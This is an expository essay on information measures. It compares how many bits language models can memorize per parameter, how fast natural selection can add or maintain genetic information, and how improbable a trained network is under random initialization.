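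Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 doubles the size of the file, but it increased what the model could memorize by only 9 percent, from an average of 3.51 bits per parameter to 3.83.

These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss weights that would store more. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, ran the same kind of test on a model with 2.2 million parameters. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, when the number was still rising slowly.

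The task affects how much a model stores per parameter more than the extra training does. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels instead of random strings, so models had to memorize only the label attached to each example. Its transformers stored about 0.78 bits per parameter. The 3.6 figure is therefore a result for one kind of model and data, not a constant of neural networks.

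### Storing facts

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied knowledge that a model can use. They invented people, gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender, and wrote short biographies from these attributes. The attributes contain 47.6 bits per person. Choosing 10 million names from 160 million possible names adds about 4 bits per person. A model that learned all 10 million biographies perfectly would hold about 516 million bits of knowledge.

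For models that learned imperfectly, they subtracted the remaining uncertainty, measured by the model's loss on the names and attribute values. They ignored the loss on the rest of the text, since a phrase like "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" isn't knowledge about anyone. Capacity peaked at about 2 bits per parameter after a model had seen each fact 1,000 times, usually in different wordings. No model exceeded 2.3 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

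The figures of two bits and 3.6 bits are measurements of different quantities. Morris and colleagues count every token of an arbitrary string, each of which the model has to predict from only the tokens before it, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their model also has to learn sentence patterns and connect each name to its facts however the text is worded. They found that a model trained this way can answer questions such as when someone was born, so it hasn't merely memorized the text word for word.

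Training time differs too. Over a million steps with 2,048 strings each, a model sees each of 36,000 strings about 57,000 times, far more than 1,000. But neither the longer training nor the need to read prose seems to explain the whole gap. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained models on bare triples in the form (Paris, capital of, France), but with random entities, and showed them each fact up to 40,000 times. They looked for the smallest model that got every fact right. On the larger datasets, these smallest models still stored only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

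Their requirement was stricter in that a model failed if it gave a single wrong answer, while the random-string test gives partial credit, but it was looser in that the correct answer only had to be the model's first choice. Another difference is that almost all the parameters in their largest model were in the table that assigns a list of numbers to each entity. I don't think anyone can yet say which of these differences accounts for the gap.

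Much higher figures are possible in theory. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a transformer needs only about √N parameters to memorize N facts. A million yes-or-no facts would then need about a thousand parameters, each holding about a thousand bits. A 16-bit parameter can't hold that much, so the proof is of little use for estimating what a real weight file can hold.

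### A 70-billion-parameter model

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes. This is about 180 times the capacity of the human genome. People have used this ratio to argue about how evolution and training compare.

The entropy of a weight file is lower than its capacity. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent that sets the rough size of the number, and seven hold the finer digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found that in trained language models the sign and the finer digits have nearly as much entropy as their bits allow, but the exponent has only about 2.6 bits of entropy out of a possible 8. Weights cluster in a narrow range of sizes, so most exponent values rarely occur. *ZipServ* (2026) found the same pattern in three models from different developers, with 2.57 to 2.74 bits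 of entropy in the exponent and about 10.6 bits in the whole weight. A program can therefore shrink these files by about a third and restore them exactly.

| What one counts | Bits per parameter | Total for 70 billion parameters | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File capacity | 16 | 1.12 trillion bits | 140 GB |
| Entropy, taking each weight separately | 10.6 | about 740 billion bits | 93 GB |
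| Random strings it could memorize | 3.6 | about 250 billion bits | 32 GB |
| Facts it could learn | 2 | about 140 billion bits | 17.5 GB |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The random-string experiments that measured capacity used models of up to 20 million parameters, and the biography experiments used models of up to about 500 million. A 70-billion-parameter model is 3,500 times larger than the first limit and 140 times larger than the second. Both rows also assume ideal training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven junk tokens with every useful one and showed each useful fact 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When they put a special marker in front of the useful text, it fell by only a factor of 2.

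Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained 16-bit weights to 8 bits and found almost no loss of knowledge. Doing the same to our model would shrink its file to 70 gigabytes and keep nearly all of its 140 billion bits of facts. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter. At that precision, our model's file would be 35 gigabytes and could hold about 49 billion bits of facts.

### The same file before training

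Before its first training step, the 70-billion-parameter model already fills 140 gigabytes, but its output is gibberish.

Entropy doesn't distinguish the untrained model from the trained one either. If the starting weights are independent draws from a bell curve, their bfloat16 exponents have about 2.5 bits of entropy each, so each weight has about 10.5 bits, almost the same as a trained weight. Because the weights are independent, the untrained model's total entropy is about 735 billion bits. The trained model's figure of 740 billion bits is only an upper limit, since it ignores any relationships that training has created among the weights. If those relationships are strong enough, the untrained file has the higher entropy, though a file of 1.12 trillion coin flips would have more than either.

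(These totals average over the random seed.)

Part of the trained file is left over from the random start. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, found that the pattern of plus and minus signs in trained networks is nearly indistinguishable from coin flips. In a transformer they trained from scratch, well under half of the signs differed from their starting values, whereas scrambling them would have changed about half. So most of the 70 billion sign bits in our model would probably be left over from its random start. The training data didn't supply these signs, but the network would fail if someone replaced them with new random ones, because training adjusted the weights' magnitudes to fit them.

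An untrained network also has room for memorized data. Tan and colleagues froze a small network and trained only an adapter, a modest set of extra weights, to memorize random strings. With one additional number to rescale the network's output, the adapter stored 2.96 bits per trainable parameter on a network pretrained on Wikipedia text and 3.23 on a network with random weights. Without the rescaling, the adapter on the random network stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the frozen output layer couldn't express confident predictions.

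Storage capacity isn't evidence of optimization in DNA either. A random sequence of 3.1 billion letters has the same capacity as the human genome, and more entropy because it lacks the genome's repeats. Some lungfish have genomes more than ten times as long as ours.

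## How fast natural selection makes genomes improbable

A genome with no history of selection contains no selected information, however long it is. Selection has to add that information one generation at a time, and a population can lose only so many of its young before it dies out. Several researchers have tried to calculate from this constraint how fast selection can add information, but their figures for animals range from a fraction of a bit to about ten thousand bits per generation.

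### The one-bit limit

If half of all offspring die before they can breed, a type of organism can at most double its share of the population each generation, and only if none of its own offspring die early. A type that starts as one in 1,024 of the population therefore needs at least ten generations to become all of it. That spread is a gain of 10 bits, so the population gains at most 1 bit per generation. If seven eighths of the offspring die, a type's share can grow at most eightfold, so the limit is the 3 bits per generation that Yudkowsky gave for parents with sixteen children.

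The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out an early version of this in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). Kimura defined genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance, which is the same as selected information. It grows in proportion to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better variant of a gene replaces a worse one. Kimura estimated this load at 0.199 natural-logarithm units per generation, or 0.29 bits. At one generation a year, this comes to roughly 10⁸ bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. Kimura took this to be the information that made higher animals better organized than their ancestors at that time.

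*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a limit that Worden derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, the long-run gain is less than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, so the limit for four offspring is about 1 bit. Worden allots a tenth of a bit per generation to the brain and estimates that animals with brains have lived through 100 million generations, which gives at most 10 million bits of brain design. The rapid growth of the human brain took up less than 1 percent of that time, so Worden concludes that we share about 99 percent of our brain design with other primates.

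Worden's unit measures how narrowly a species' observable traits are distributed, which is not quite the same as selected information. If half of one species has blue eyes and half has brown, a species with only blue eyes has 1 bit more. Halving the spread of body weights also adds 1 bit. A small population that lost its brown eyes through drift would therefore gain a bit without any selection. A species whose average weight doubled would gain no bits if the spread stayed the same.

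### MacKay's model with recombination

The doubling argument assumes that a type spreads only when its members outbreed the others. In a sexual species, recombination can also assemble a type from pieces that different parents carry. The physicist David MacKay studied this in 1999 with a deliberately simplified model, which Worden summarizes. Each genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies. MacKay found that a population gains up to about 1 bit per generation if mutation is its only source of variation, but can gain on the order of √G bits with recombination. For a genome of 10⁸ sites, that is about 10,000 bits per generation.

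We can check this with G = 10,000, starting from a population where each site is equally likely to be good or bad. The average genome has 5,000 good sites, with a standard deviation of √G/2, or 50. The upper half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the survivors average about 40 more good sites than the original population. Their children inherit this gain, which equals 0.4√G.

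In KL divergence, the same generation gains very little. Each site used to be good 50 percent of the time and is now good 50.4 percent of the time. For a small shift δ away from one half, the divergence at one site is

(2/ln 2) · δ²,

which here is 0.000046 bits. Ten thousand sites make 0.46 bits. The result doesn't depend on G, because a longer genome gains more good sites but the shift at each site is smaller. Before the survivors mate, their genomes diverge from the reference by a full bit, since every one comes from the better half. Shuffling the sites then destroys slightly more than half of that bit.

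A puzzle that the programmer Wei Dai posted in 2007 has the same structure. A student who knows nothing takes a true-or-false test, and a friend with the answer key can send only one bit. Saying whether most of the answers are true or false helps more than sending one answer, because the student can then give the more common answer to every question. With 10,000 questions, this yields about 40 more correct answers than guessing. The whole answer sheet still carries only 0.46 bits about the key, because each answer is 50.4 percent reliable and the student can't tell which ones are right. In another of Wei Dai's examples, ten answers that are each 60 percent reliable carry 0.29 bits in total, although six of them are right on average.

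So far this favors the one-bit limit. But the divergence grows with the square of the shift. After t generations, the population has about 0.4t√G extra good sites and a divergence of about 0.46t² bits, as long as t is small compared with √G. The second generation alone adds 1.4 bits and the tenth adds 8.7, even though only half the offspring die each time. Later, the gain in good sites slows down because the genomes become more alike. Following the same model to the end for 10,000 sites gives:

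| Generations | Extra good sites | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 0.46 bits |
| 2 | 80 | 1.8 bits |
| 10 | 400 | 46 bits |
| 50 | 1,940 | 1,120 bits |
| 100 | 3,580 | 4,100 bits |
| 197 | 5,000 | 10,000 bits |

Over all 197 generations, KL divergence grows by an average of 51 bits per generation, or about half of √G. MacKay's rate therefore holds for KL divergence too, though not at the start. Optimization power is similar. After ten generations, the average genome is eight standard deviations above the original mean. Only about one random genome in 2⁵⁰ is at least that good, so the optimization power is about 50 bits, compared with a KL divergence of 46 bits.

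(These numbers assume that recombination makes the sites independent again in every generation, and that the population is too large for drift to eliminate good variants. If each child has only two parents, the gains after the first generation are somewhat smaller.)

Selection alone can at most double the share of any existing genome, but selection followed by recombination can raise a genome's probability much more. The genome with all 10,000 sites good starts with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. One round of selection and shuffling makes it about 2¹¹⁵ times as probable, though still far too rare to turn up. This happens even though no survivor has that genome, because its parts are slightly more frequent among the survivors and shuffling combines them.

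### Whether fitness adds up

Worden objects, with some reason, that MacKay never properly defined information. Counting good sites exaggerates the early gains, and a random genome, with half its sites good, would already score G/2. Worden adds that only a privileged observer could tell which sites are good. Using KL divergence instead removes the credit for sites that are good by chance, but it doesn't make the one-bit limit hold. If every site were a separate visible trait, Worden's own unit would give the numbers in the table's last column.

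Worden's main objection is that fitness isn't a sum. How a protein folds depends on its whole sequence, so an enzyme can't improve from useless to perfect through thousands of independent changes. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes, so fitness is more like a product than a sum, and one broken enzyme can reduce it to zero. An eye or a brain works only if many parts fit together. Worden also points out that bad variants should vastly outnumber good ones, so a good variant may take many generations to appear.

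To show what a realistic rate might be, Worden imagines an innovation that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 percent, such as an organ that lets a fish detect electric fields. It is too improbable to arise all at once, so it evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each adding 2 percent to fitness. At the start of each stage, one individual in 16 has the right variant by chance, and the variant takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The ten stages take about 1,300 generations, which is 0.03 bits per generation. Worden can't think of any way for sex to speed up the spread of a variant that already exists.

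However, the example assumes its conclusion by starting each stage only after the previous one has finished. If the ten pieces were useful separately, all ten could spread at the same time in a sexual population, and recombination would bring them together. The innovation would then take about 130 generations instead of 1,300. If each piece is useless without the earlier ones, Worden's calculation is correct. The speed depends on whether a variant that helps in one genome also helps in most others. This can be true whether fitness effects add or multiply. If each good variant multiplies fitness by 1.01, for example, it raises fitness by the same proportion in every genome.

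MacKay claimed only that fitness is roughly linear locally: the effects of many small changes to an already working genome approximately add. This is plausible for traits like height, but not at all for the evolution of an enzyme from scratch. Hledík and colleagues note that genome-wide association studies, which search for links between genetic variants and traits, often find traits influenced by many positions with small effects. This supports MacKay's assumption but doesn't show that such traits account for most of what has evolved.

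*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* describes the opposite extreme, a standard model in which changing any site alters the effect of every other site. Biologists call such interactions epistasis. A population starts with a random genome and accepts beneficial mutations until no single change would improve it. With maximal epistasis, a genome of 5 million sites stops evolving after only about 17 mutations, whereas about 75 percent of its sites would change without epistasis. Although only about one site in 300,000 has changed, a mutation at any site would now reduce fitness.

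In that model, each genome has 15 million neighbors that differ from it at one site, so about one random genome in 15 million is better than all its neighbors. Reaching such a genome therefore amounts to about 24 bits of optimization power, whereas counting 2 bits for every site that selection protects would give 10 million bits. Real genomes lie between the two extremes, and neither the rate of √G nor the figure of 17 mutations describes any actual species.

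It is less clear why Worden's derivation ruled out fast gains. MacKay blamed its treatment of fitness as an absolute chance of having children instead of a competition. Worden calls this explanation a red herring. Wei Dai thought the derivation had left out the mixing of chromosomes, but Worden says it covers recombination. Worden concedes that the mathematics was not rigorous. Since MacKay's model is consistent and exceeds the limit, a valid proof of the limit would need some assumption that excludes the model.

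### A bound proportional to population size

Hledík and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require fitness to be additive. They measure KL divergence from neutral evolution at three levels. At the population level, they compare the probabilities of different populations, each described by how common every genotype is. At the genotype level, they pick one genome at random from the population, and at the phenotype level they look at that organism's traits. The three are always in the same order:

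population information ≥ genotype information ≥ phenotype information.

Each step from population to genotype to phenotype discards some detail, which can't make the selected and neutral distributions easier to tell apart. Selection may reduce the variety within populations without making any particular genome more common on average, and this effect counts as information only at the population level. Information is also lost between genotype and phenotype when different genomes produce overlapping traits, or when selection acts on a trait that nobody measured.

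The bound uses the **cost of selection**, which measures how much relative fitness varies within the population:

C = Σ x_g ŵ_g log₂ ŵ_g.

Here x_g is the share of genotype g and ŵ_g is its fitness divided by the population average. If half the population has a relative fitness of 2 and half has 0, the cost is 1 bit. If one eighth has a relative fitness of 8 and the rest have 0, the cost is 3 bits. Yudkowsky's "selection pressure" in bits is therefore the same as this cost. An organism's capacity to reproduce limits its relative fitness, and so also limits the cost.

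In one generation, population information can grow by at most

k × N × (average C),

where N is the population size. For asexual species k is 1, and it is 2 for sexual species if selection affects the choice of both parents. The reason for the factor N is that each place for a parent in the next generation is a separate draw. C is the KL divergence of one such draw with selection from the same draw without it, and kN independent draws add up to kN times as much. Over many generations, the final information can't exceed the starting information plus the sum of these costs.

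For an asexual population of 1,000 that loses half its offspring, the old limit was 1 bit per generation and the new one is 1,000. Wei Dai had made a similar argument in 2007, noting that it takes 995 bits to specify which 500 of 1,000 individuals survive. Yudkowsky replied that this isn't the amount of information that ends up in the gene pool's variant frequencies after sexual reshuffling. Both were right, but they were measuring information at different levels. In the first generation of MacKay's model, with 1,000 parents, population information could rise by as much as 2,000 bits, while a single genome gains 0.46 bits.

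### Why weak selection is efficient

How close a population gets to the upper bound depends on the strength of selection. Hledík and colleagues analyze a beneficial variant that starts as a single copy in a population of 100. Drift alone would give it a 1 percent chance of taking over. In the most extreme case, only its carrier may reproduce, so the variant takes over in one generation. This gains log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits of information and requires 6.6 bits of selection.

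An advantage of about 0.8 percent raises the variant's chance of taking over from 1 percent to 2 percent. This adds 0.0056 bits of information at a total cost of 0.00006 bits, or nearly 100 bits of information per bit of cost. The maximum is N bits per unit of cost, and only weak selection approaches it.

Strong selection is inefficient because it changes the path a population takes as well as where it ends up. A variant that takes over in one generation has followed a path that drift would almost never produce, and some of the selection goes into making that path happen. But once the variant has taken over, the population looks the same whether the process took one generation or a thousand. Weak selection mostly leaves the path to drift and slightly shifts the odds of where the population ends up. Hledík and colleagues say that Kimura and Worden found much stricter limits because their deterministic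 models leave out drift.

One weakly selected position has almost no effect on an organism, so the advantage is real only if many such positions can work together. Hledík and colleagues tested this with a simulated population of 40 individuals that each had 1,000 positions with two possible variants. Parents' genomes mixed freely, and each good variant raised fitness by 1 percent. The starting genomes were random, with about 500 good variants each. Once selection and mutation balanced, the distribution of the number of good variants differed by 88 bits from the one expected without selection. That is only 0.088 bits per position, which corresponds to having the good variant about 67 percent of the time. But 670 good variants out of 1,000 is more than ten standard deviations above the average for random genomes.

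The cost of holding the population there was 0.0012 bits per generation. Selection was barely visible at any one position.

They also calculated the ceiling for N = 10,000, roughly humans' historical effective population size. With k = 2 and a cost of 0.03 bits per generation, the ceiling is 600 bits per generation. A million generations would allow 600 million bits, about 10 percent of the human genome's capacity. Kimura's rate would give about 290,000 bits in that time.

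Hledík and colleagues consider it unlikely that this happened. Some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and the direction of selection may have changed, which would have undone earlier gains. The figure is also a limit on population information, and any one genome may contain less. The calculation does show that the death rate alone can't limit human evolution to a few bits per generation.

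### Keeping information despite mutation

In the 1,000-position simulation, selection must keep removing bad variants even after the gains have stopped, because mutation keeps turning good variants into bad ones. A limit on how fast a genome can gain information therefore doesn't determine how much it can maintain. In 2007, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* tried to calculate that amount for mammals.

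Yudkowsky started from a rule known as "one mutation, one death". A harmful mutation stays in the population until its carriers fail to reproduce. If it kills only one in 10,000 carriers, it may spread to about 10,000 individuals before it causes a death, so a mild mutation eventually causes as many deaths as a severe one. Every meaningful base therefore needs the same amount of selection to protect it. Assuming about 1 bit of selection per generation and one copying error per 10⁸ bases, Yudkowsky concluded that selection could protect at most 10⁸ bases, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per base.

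Aaronson's objection about two senses of information, with its analogy of a programmer who can set only K bits, was a reply to the speed limit, so it didn't refute Yudkowsky's actual argument for the 25-megabyte figure. After rereading the essay, Aaronson posted an update saying that the figure rested on different and much stronger grounds than he had thought. It depends on how many bases selection can protect at the same time, not on how many generations have passed.

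Aaronson also saw a way for a genome to reliably hold far more than 10⁸ bits. Engineers protect data by adding redundant symbols, so that a computer can detect and reverse errors. A genome could do something similar if many genes were able to compensate for damage to a few others, but he thought this unlikely in real biology.

Another comment argued that either mutation is slow enough for selection to keep functional DNA nearly intact, or a large part of that DNA turns random. Its example was a long string of bits in which someone corrects one bit at each step, and then two bits chosen at random flip. Even with the best choice of corrections, only three quarters of the string can stay correct in the long run. The comment assumed that a partly random genome no longer works.

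The bound failed because one death can remove several mutations, even if removing a mutation always requires a death. In Yudkowsky's own simulation, each pair of parents had four children, and the better half of all the children survived. With a mutation rate of 0.1, the genomes supported about 20 bits of information, while the bound allowed only 10.

Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster and tried it with 1,000 individuals and 1,000 sites. Across mutation rates from 0.03 to 0.14, the number of good sites that survived was proportional to 1/m², where m is the mutation rate per site, not to 1/m, as Yudkowsky had assumed. Running the simulation for 5,000 generations instead of 300 made little difference. A population of 100 kept about a third fewer good sites but followed the same rule. Counting good sites is less misleading here than in MacKay's model, because mutation in these runs only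 turned good sites bad, so the count would have fallen to zero without selection.

A summary of the dispute on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, explains where the square in 1/m² comes from. Suppose the average genome carries n harmful mutations. With random mating, the number varies between individuals by about √n, so removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about 0.8√n. If each child has U new mutations, selection removes them as fast as they arise when n is about 1.6U². In a genome of G sites with a mutation rate of m per site, U is Gm, so harmful mutations remain a small fraction of the genome as long as G is well below 1/m².

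Wei Dai's simulation at a mutation rate of 0.005 provides a rough check of the formula. Each child had 5 new mutations on average, for which the formula predicts about 39 bad sites. The simulation settled at 53. For humans, 1/m² is about 10¹⁶, more than a million times the length of the genome. Wei Dai concluded that this argument gives no reason to think most human DNA is junk.

This result depends on very efficient selection. The program ranks individuals by their number of good sites and removes exactly the worse half, whereas real animals often die for reasons unrelated to their genes. Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation but still believed that some limit exists, and the LessWrong summary notes that a failed upper bound doesn't show that the genome holds more than 25 megabytes. Later estimates do suggest that more than 10⁸ bases of DNA are constrained, since the lowest estimate for the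 present-day human genome is 220 million.

Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, derived the inverse square without counting good sites. In the paper's thought experiment, an imprisoned geneticist can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. After many generations she releases them, and a colleague catches one fly, reads its genome and works out what she was selecting for. The amount she can send is the transmitted information from the selection rule to a single genome. Watkins allows the colleague only one fly because a message spread across the whole population wouldn't help to build any individual. In the model, every possible genome is equally likely to be the geneticist's target, so transmitted and selected information are equal.

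Selection can keep every fly identical to the target if the genome is no longer than about 0.69/u, where u is the mutation rate per site. The chemist Manfred Eigen had found this limit in research on the origin of life. Beyond it, errors build up faster than selection can remove them. But with sexual reproduction, a much longer genome can carry more information, up to about 0.11/u² bits, even though each site is only slightly more likely than chance to match the target. At a mutation rate of one in a thousand, the short genome holds about 690 bits and the long one about 115,000.

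This holds only if the population is sexual and has at least about 1/(4u) members. Without recombination, selection can maintain at most on the order of log(N)/u bits, so an asexual population would need to be exponentially large to match a sexual one. Watkins simulated sexual and asexual breeding with 500 individuals and found the expected large difference at low mutation rates.

Watkins compares these long genomes to error-correcting codes, the loophole Aaronson had raised. A trait that depends on thousands of sites can be reliable even though no individual site is. This also answers the comment about the string of bits, since a partly random genome can still work if development responds to the overall balance of many sites. Watkins accepts that some parts, such as the basic machinery of cells, have to be encoded exactly, and that Eigen's limit applies to those. The rest of the genome might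 use a diffuse code, but Watkins doesn't know whether such codes tend to evolve or would remain stable if they did.

Hledík and colleagues extend the result to populations too small to meet Watkins's condition, including ours. With strong selection, each unit of cost maintains about 0.69/μ bits, where μ is the mutation rate. With weak selection and free recombination, it maintains up to about N/μ bits, where N is the population size. For N = 10,000 and μ = 10⁻⁸, that is a trillion bits per unit of cost, far more than the 6.2 billion bits the human genome can hold. Interactions between sites and the tendency of neighboring stretches of DNA to be inherited together would lower the figure, and nobody has yet derived a general limit that includes them.

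## How improbable a trained network is

For a network, the counterpart of neutral evolution is random initialization. Suppose an engineer draws fresh starting weights over and over, trains none of them, and counts how often the untrained network happens to do at least as well as the trained one. Then

selected bits = −log₂ P(random network's loss ≤ trained network's loss).

A trained network's optimization power is the improbability, measured in bits, of a random network achieving a loss at least as low. If one random network in 1,000 did as well, the optimization power would be about 10 bits. The figure depends on which data the engineer uses to calculate the loss. A network that has memorized its training examples can have a loss on them that extremely few random networks would match, even if many would match its loss on new examples.

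The chance of drawing a useful network at random is too small to measure by sampling, because a million draws are unlikely to find anything much rarer than about one in a million, or 20 bits. Researchers therefore either study tiny networks or estimate what fraction of the space of possible weights good networks fill.

### One solution or all of them

A hypothetical network has ten weights, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Training puts every weight inside its own window of width 1/8, and the network works as long as the weights stay in these windows. A random draw hits all ten windows with probability 8⁻¹⁰, or 2⁻³⁰, which corresponds to 30 bits.

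Now suppose four of the weights can take any value without affecting what the network computes. The count falls to 18 bits. Suppose also that the other six belong to interchangeable neurons, so the network computes the same thing whichever weight falls in which window. Six weights can be arranged in 720 ways, and if the windows don't overlap, each arrangement is a separate region of the same size. Counting all of them lowers the total to 8.5 bits.

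Real networks have both features. Neurons in a hidden layer can trade places if their connections move with them, and in a layer of 512 neurons, the possible orderings reduce the count by about 3,900 bits. There are also flat directions, along which weights can change without affecting the output. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found that several pixels were never used in a set of handwritten digit images, so the weights connected to those pixels could take any value.

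Flatness matters a great deal when there are many weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a solution twice as wide in each of N directions fills 2ᴺ times the volume, a difference of N bits. But narrow solutions can fill more volume in total if there are enough of them. An estimate made around one trained network therefore gives only an upper limit on the bits. It leaves out reordered copies of that network and unrelated networks that work just as well, and only the copies are easy to count.

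### Measuring the volume around one network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the chance that a random draw lands near a given trained network and behaves like it. They require that the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions average less than 0.01 nats. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, equal to 1.44 bits.) The basic method has three steps:

1. Pick a random direction in the space of weights, starting from the trained network.
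2. Search for the distance at which the divergence reaches the limit.
3. Repeat for many directions, raise each distance to the power n, where n is the number of weights, and average. Multiplying by a constant for n-dimensional spheres gives the volume.

In two dimensions, this is like finding the area of a pond from a raft in the middle by measuring the distance to the shore in many directions. The volume can be infinite because some flat directions go on forever. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by how likely initialization is to produce it, which turns the volume into a probability.

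The average is correct in principle but nearly always far too small in practice, because almost all the volume lies in rare directions that the sample misses. Suppose the region extends 1 unit in half of its directions and 100 units in the other half. Its volume is that of a sphere with a radius of 10. But a random direction mixes all the axes, so it reaches the region's edge at about 1.4 units because of the short ones. The estimate is then too small by a factor of seven, or 2.8 bits, per weight.

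To reduce this error, they sample flat directions more often and correct for having done so. Adam, a common version of gradient descent, already keeps a running average of the squared slope for each weight, so estimating which directions are flat takes little extra computation. This gave larger volume estimates, which are better because the method is unlikely to overestimate by much. The chance of a result 10ᵐ times too big is at most one in 10ᵐ.

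They tried the method on a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, an image classifier with 3.4 million, and Pythia 31M, a small language model. For Pythia, the chance that a random draw lands in the region is about 1 in 10 to the power 360 million. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter.

The figure of 39 bits is more than a 16-bit weight can hold. This is possible because the reference is a bell curve, not a uniform distribution, so large weights are very unlikely. A weight that training has moved to six standard deviations from zero contributes 26 bits, not counting the precision with which it must be set. Some of the 39 bits may come from weights like that, and some from the method's tendency to underestimate volume. Both this error and the omission of other good regions make the figure too high. Using only 20 passages of text for the comparison has the opposite effect,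 since requiring the same behavior on more text could shrink the region.

In Pythia, the volume grew roughly as the limit to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters. Raising the limit a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1 nat, would therefore remove about 3.3 bits per parameter and still leave more than a billion bits.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared an image classifier that generalizes with one that doesn't. They trained the first normally and "poisoned" the second by training it to do badly on a separate set of images while still fitting its training data. The poisoned network had the larger volume until about 30,000 steps, around the time that the loss on the poison images split sharply from the loss on ordinary new images. By the end of training it had the smaller volume, and so more bits, whether or not they corrected for flat directions.

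A network with more selected bits isn't necessarily better. Memorizing exceptions restricts the weights further, which raises the number of selected bits even as performance on new data gets worse.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies how the volume of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" becomes stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss exceeds the solution's own by at most ε. For small ε, apart from a logarithmic factor,

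V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the **local learning coefficient**. Each time ε is cut in half, pinning down the solution takes about λ more bits.

For example, if the loss is w₁² + w₂², the good region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, w₂ is free, and the good region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w₁⁴, the bottom of the valley is flatter and λ = 1/4. A network with d weights and no flat directions would have λ = d/2, and flatness lowers λ below that.

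*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects this coefficient to minimum description length, the principle that the best model of some data is the one that allows the shortest message. In this setup, a sender and a receiver agree on an architecture. The sender first describes a network, then uses its predictions to compress n data points. The number of bits needed to describe the network is −log₂ of its region's share of the total volume, so a network with a large region has a short description.

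A stricter ε makes the predictions more accurate but the description longer. With n data points, the best compromise is an ε of about 1/n, and describing the network then takes about

λ log₂ n bits.

This is selected information measured to the precision that the data justify. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that the architecture can represent their true distribution exactly. Neither assumption holds for language.

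To estimate λ, Urdshals and colleagues start from the trained weights and run gradient descent with added noise and a pull back toward the starting point. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the sampled networks − loss of the trained network),

where nβ controls how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. They applied this to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and checked the results against rounding. Networks with a higher λ needed more distinct values per weight to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5 nats. Over selected stretches of training, a straight line fit the relationship almost perfectly. That is encouraging, though both quantities generally rise during training, so some agreement was likely anyway.

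The estimates of λ are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues themselves call these absolute values unrealistic. If λ were 500 and n were a trillion, the description would take 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, which is far too little to hold a language model's knowledge. The volume estimates for Pythia 31M imply an exponent near half the number of parameters, about 15 million. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the gap comes from measuring divergence instead of loss, or from weighting by the bell curve.

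Another possible explanation is that the sampler moved too far from the trained network. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30, so by their formula an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks' loss was on average 3.3 nats per token higher than the trained network's. Such networks give the correct token a probability about 28 times lower, so they can hardly be near the same solution. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) found that this kind of sampler moved the weights well outside the local region, and so treated its output as a response to larger disturbances. A stronger preference for low loss would keep the sampler closer, but *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the sampler would also move less and give noisier estimates.

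### PAC-Bayes bounds

Selected information also limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data, through results called PAC-Bayes bounds. These start with a prior, a distribution over networks that someone must fix before seeing the data. Training then produces another distribution, the posterior. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) explains that the bounds penalize a posterior for departing from the prior, usually by the KL divergence between them. This divergence is the selected information, with the prior as the reference.

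The simplest case has one final network h, which the prior gives a probability of 2⁻ᶜ. If m independent examples test whether an answer is right or wrong, then with 95 percent confidence

drop in accuracy ≤ √[(C ln 2 + ln 20) / 2m].

Guaranteeing a drop of at most 10 percentage points requires about 35 examples per bit. If C is too large, the formula allows a drop of 100 points or more, so it gives no useful limit.

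Many researchers base the prior on a compression scheme instead of random initialization. They give each network a probability that halves for every extra bit in its compressed file, so C is roughly the length of that file. Under this kind of prior, more parameters don't necessarily mean more bits. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that bounds can become tighter as models grow, because larger models may compress better.

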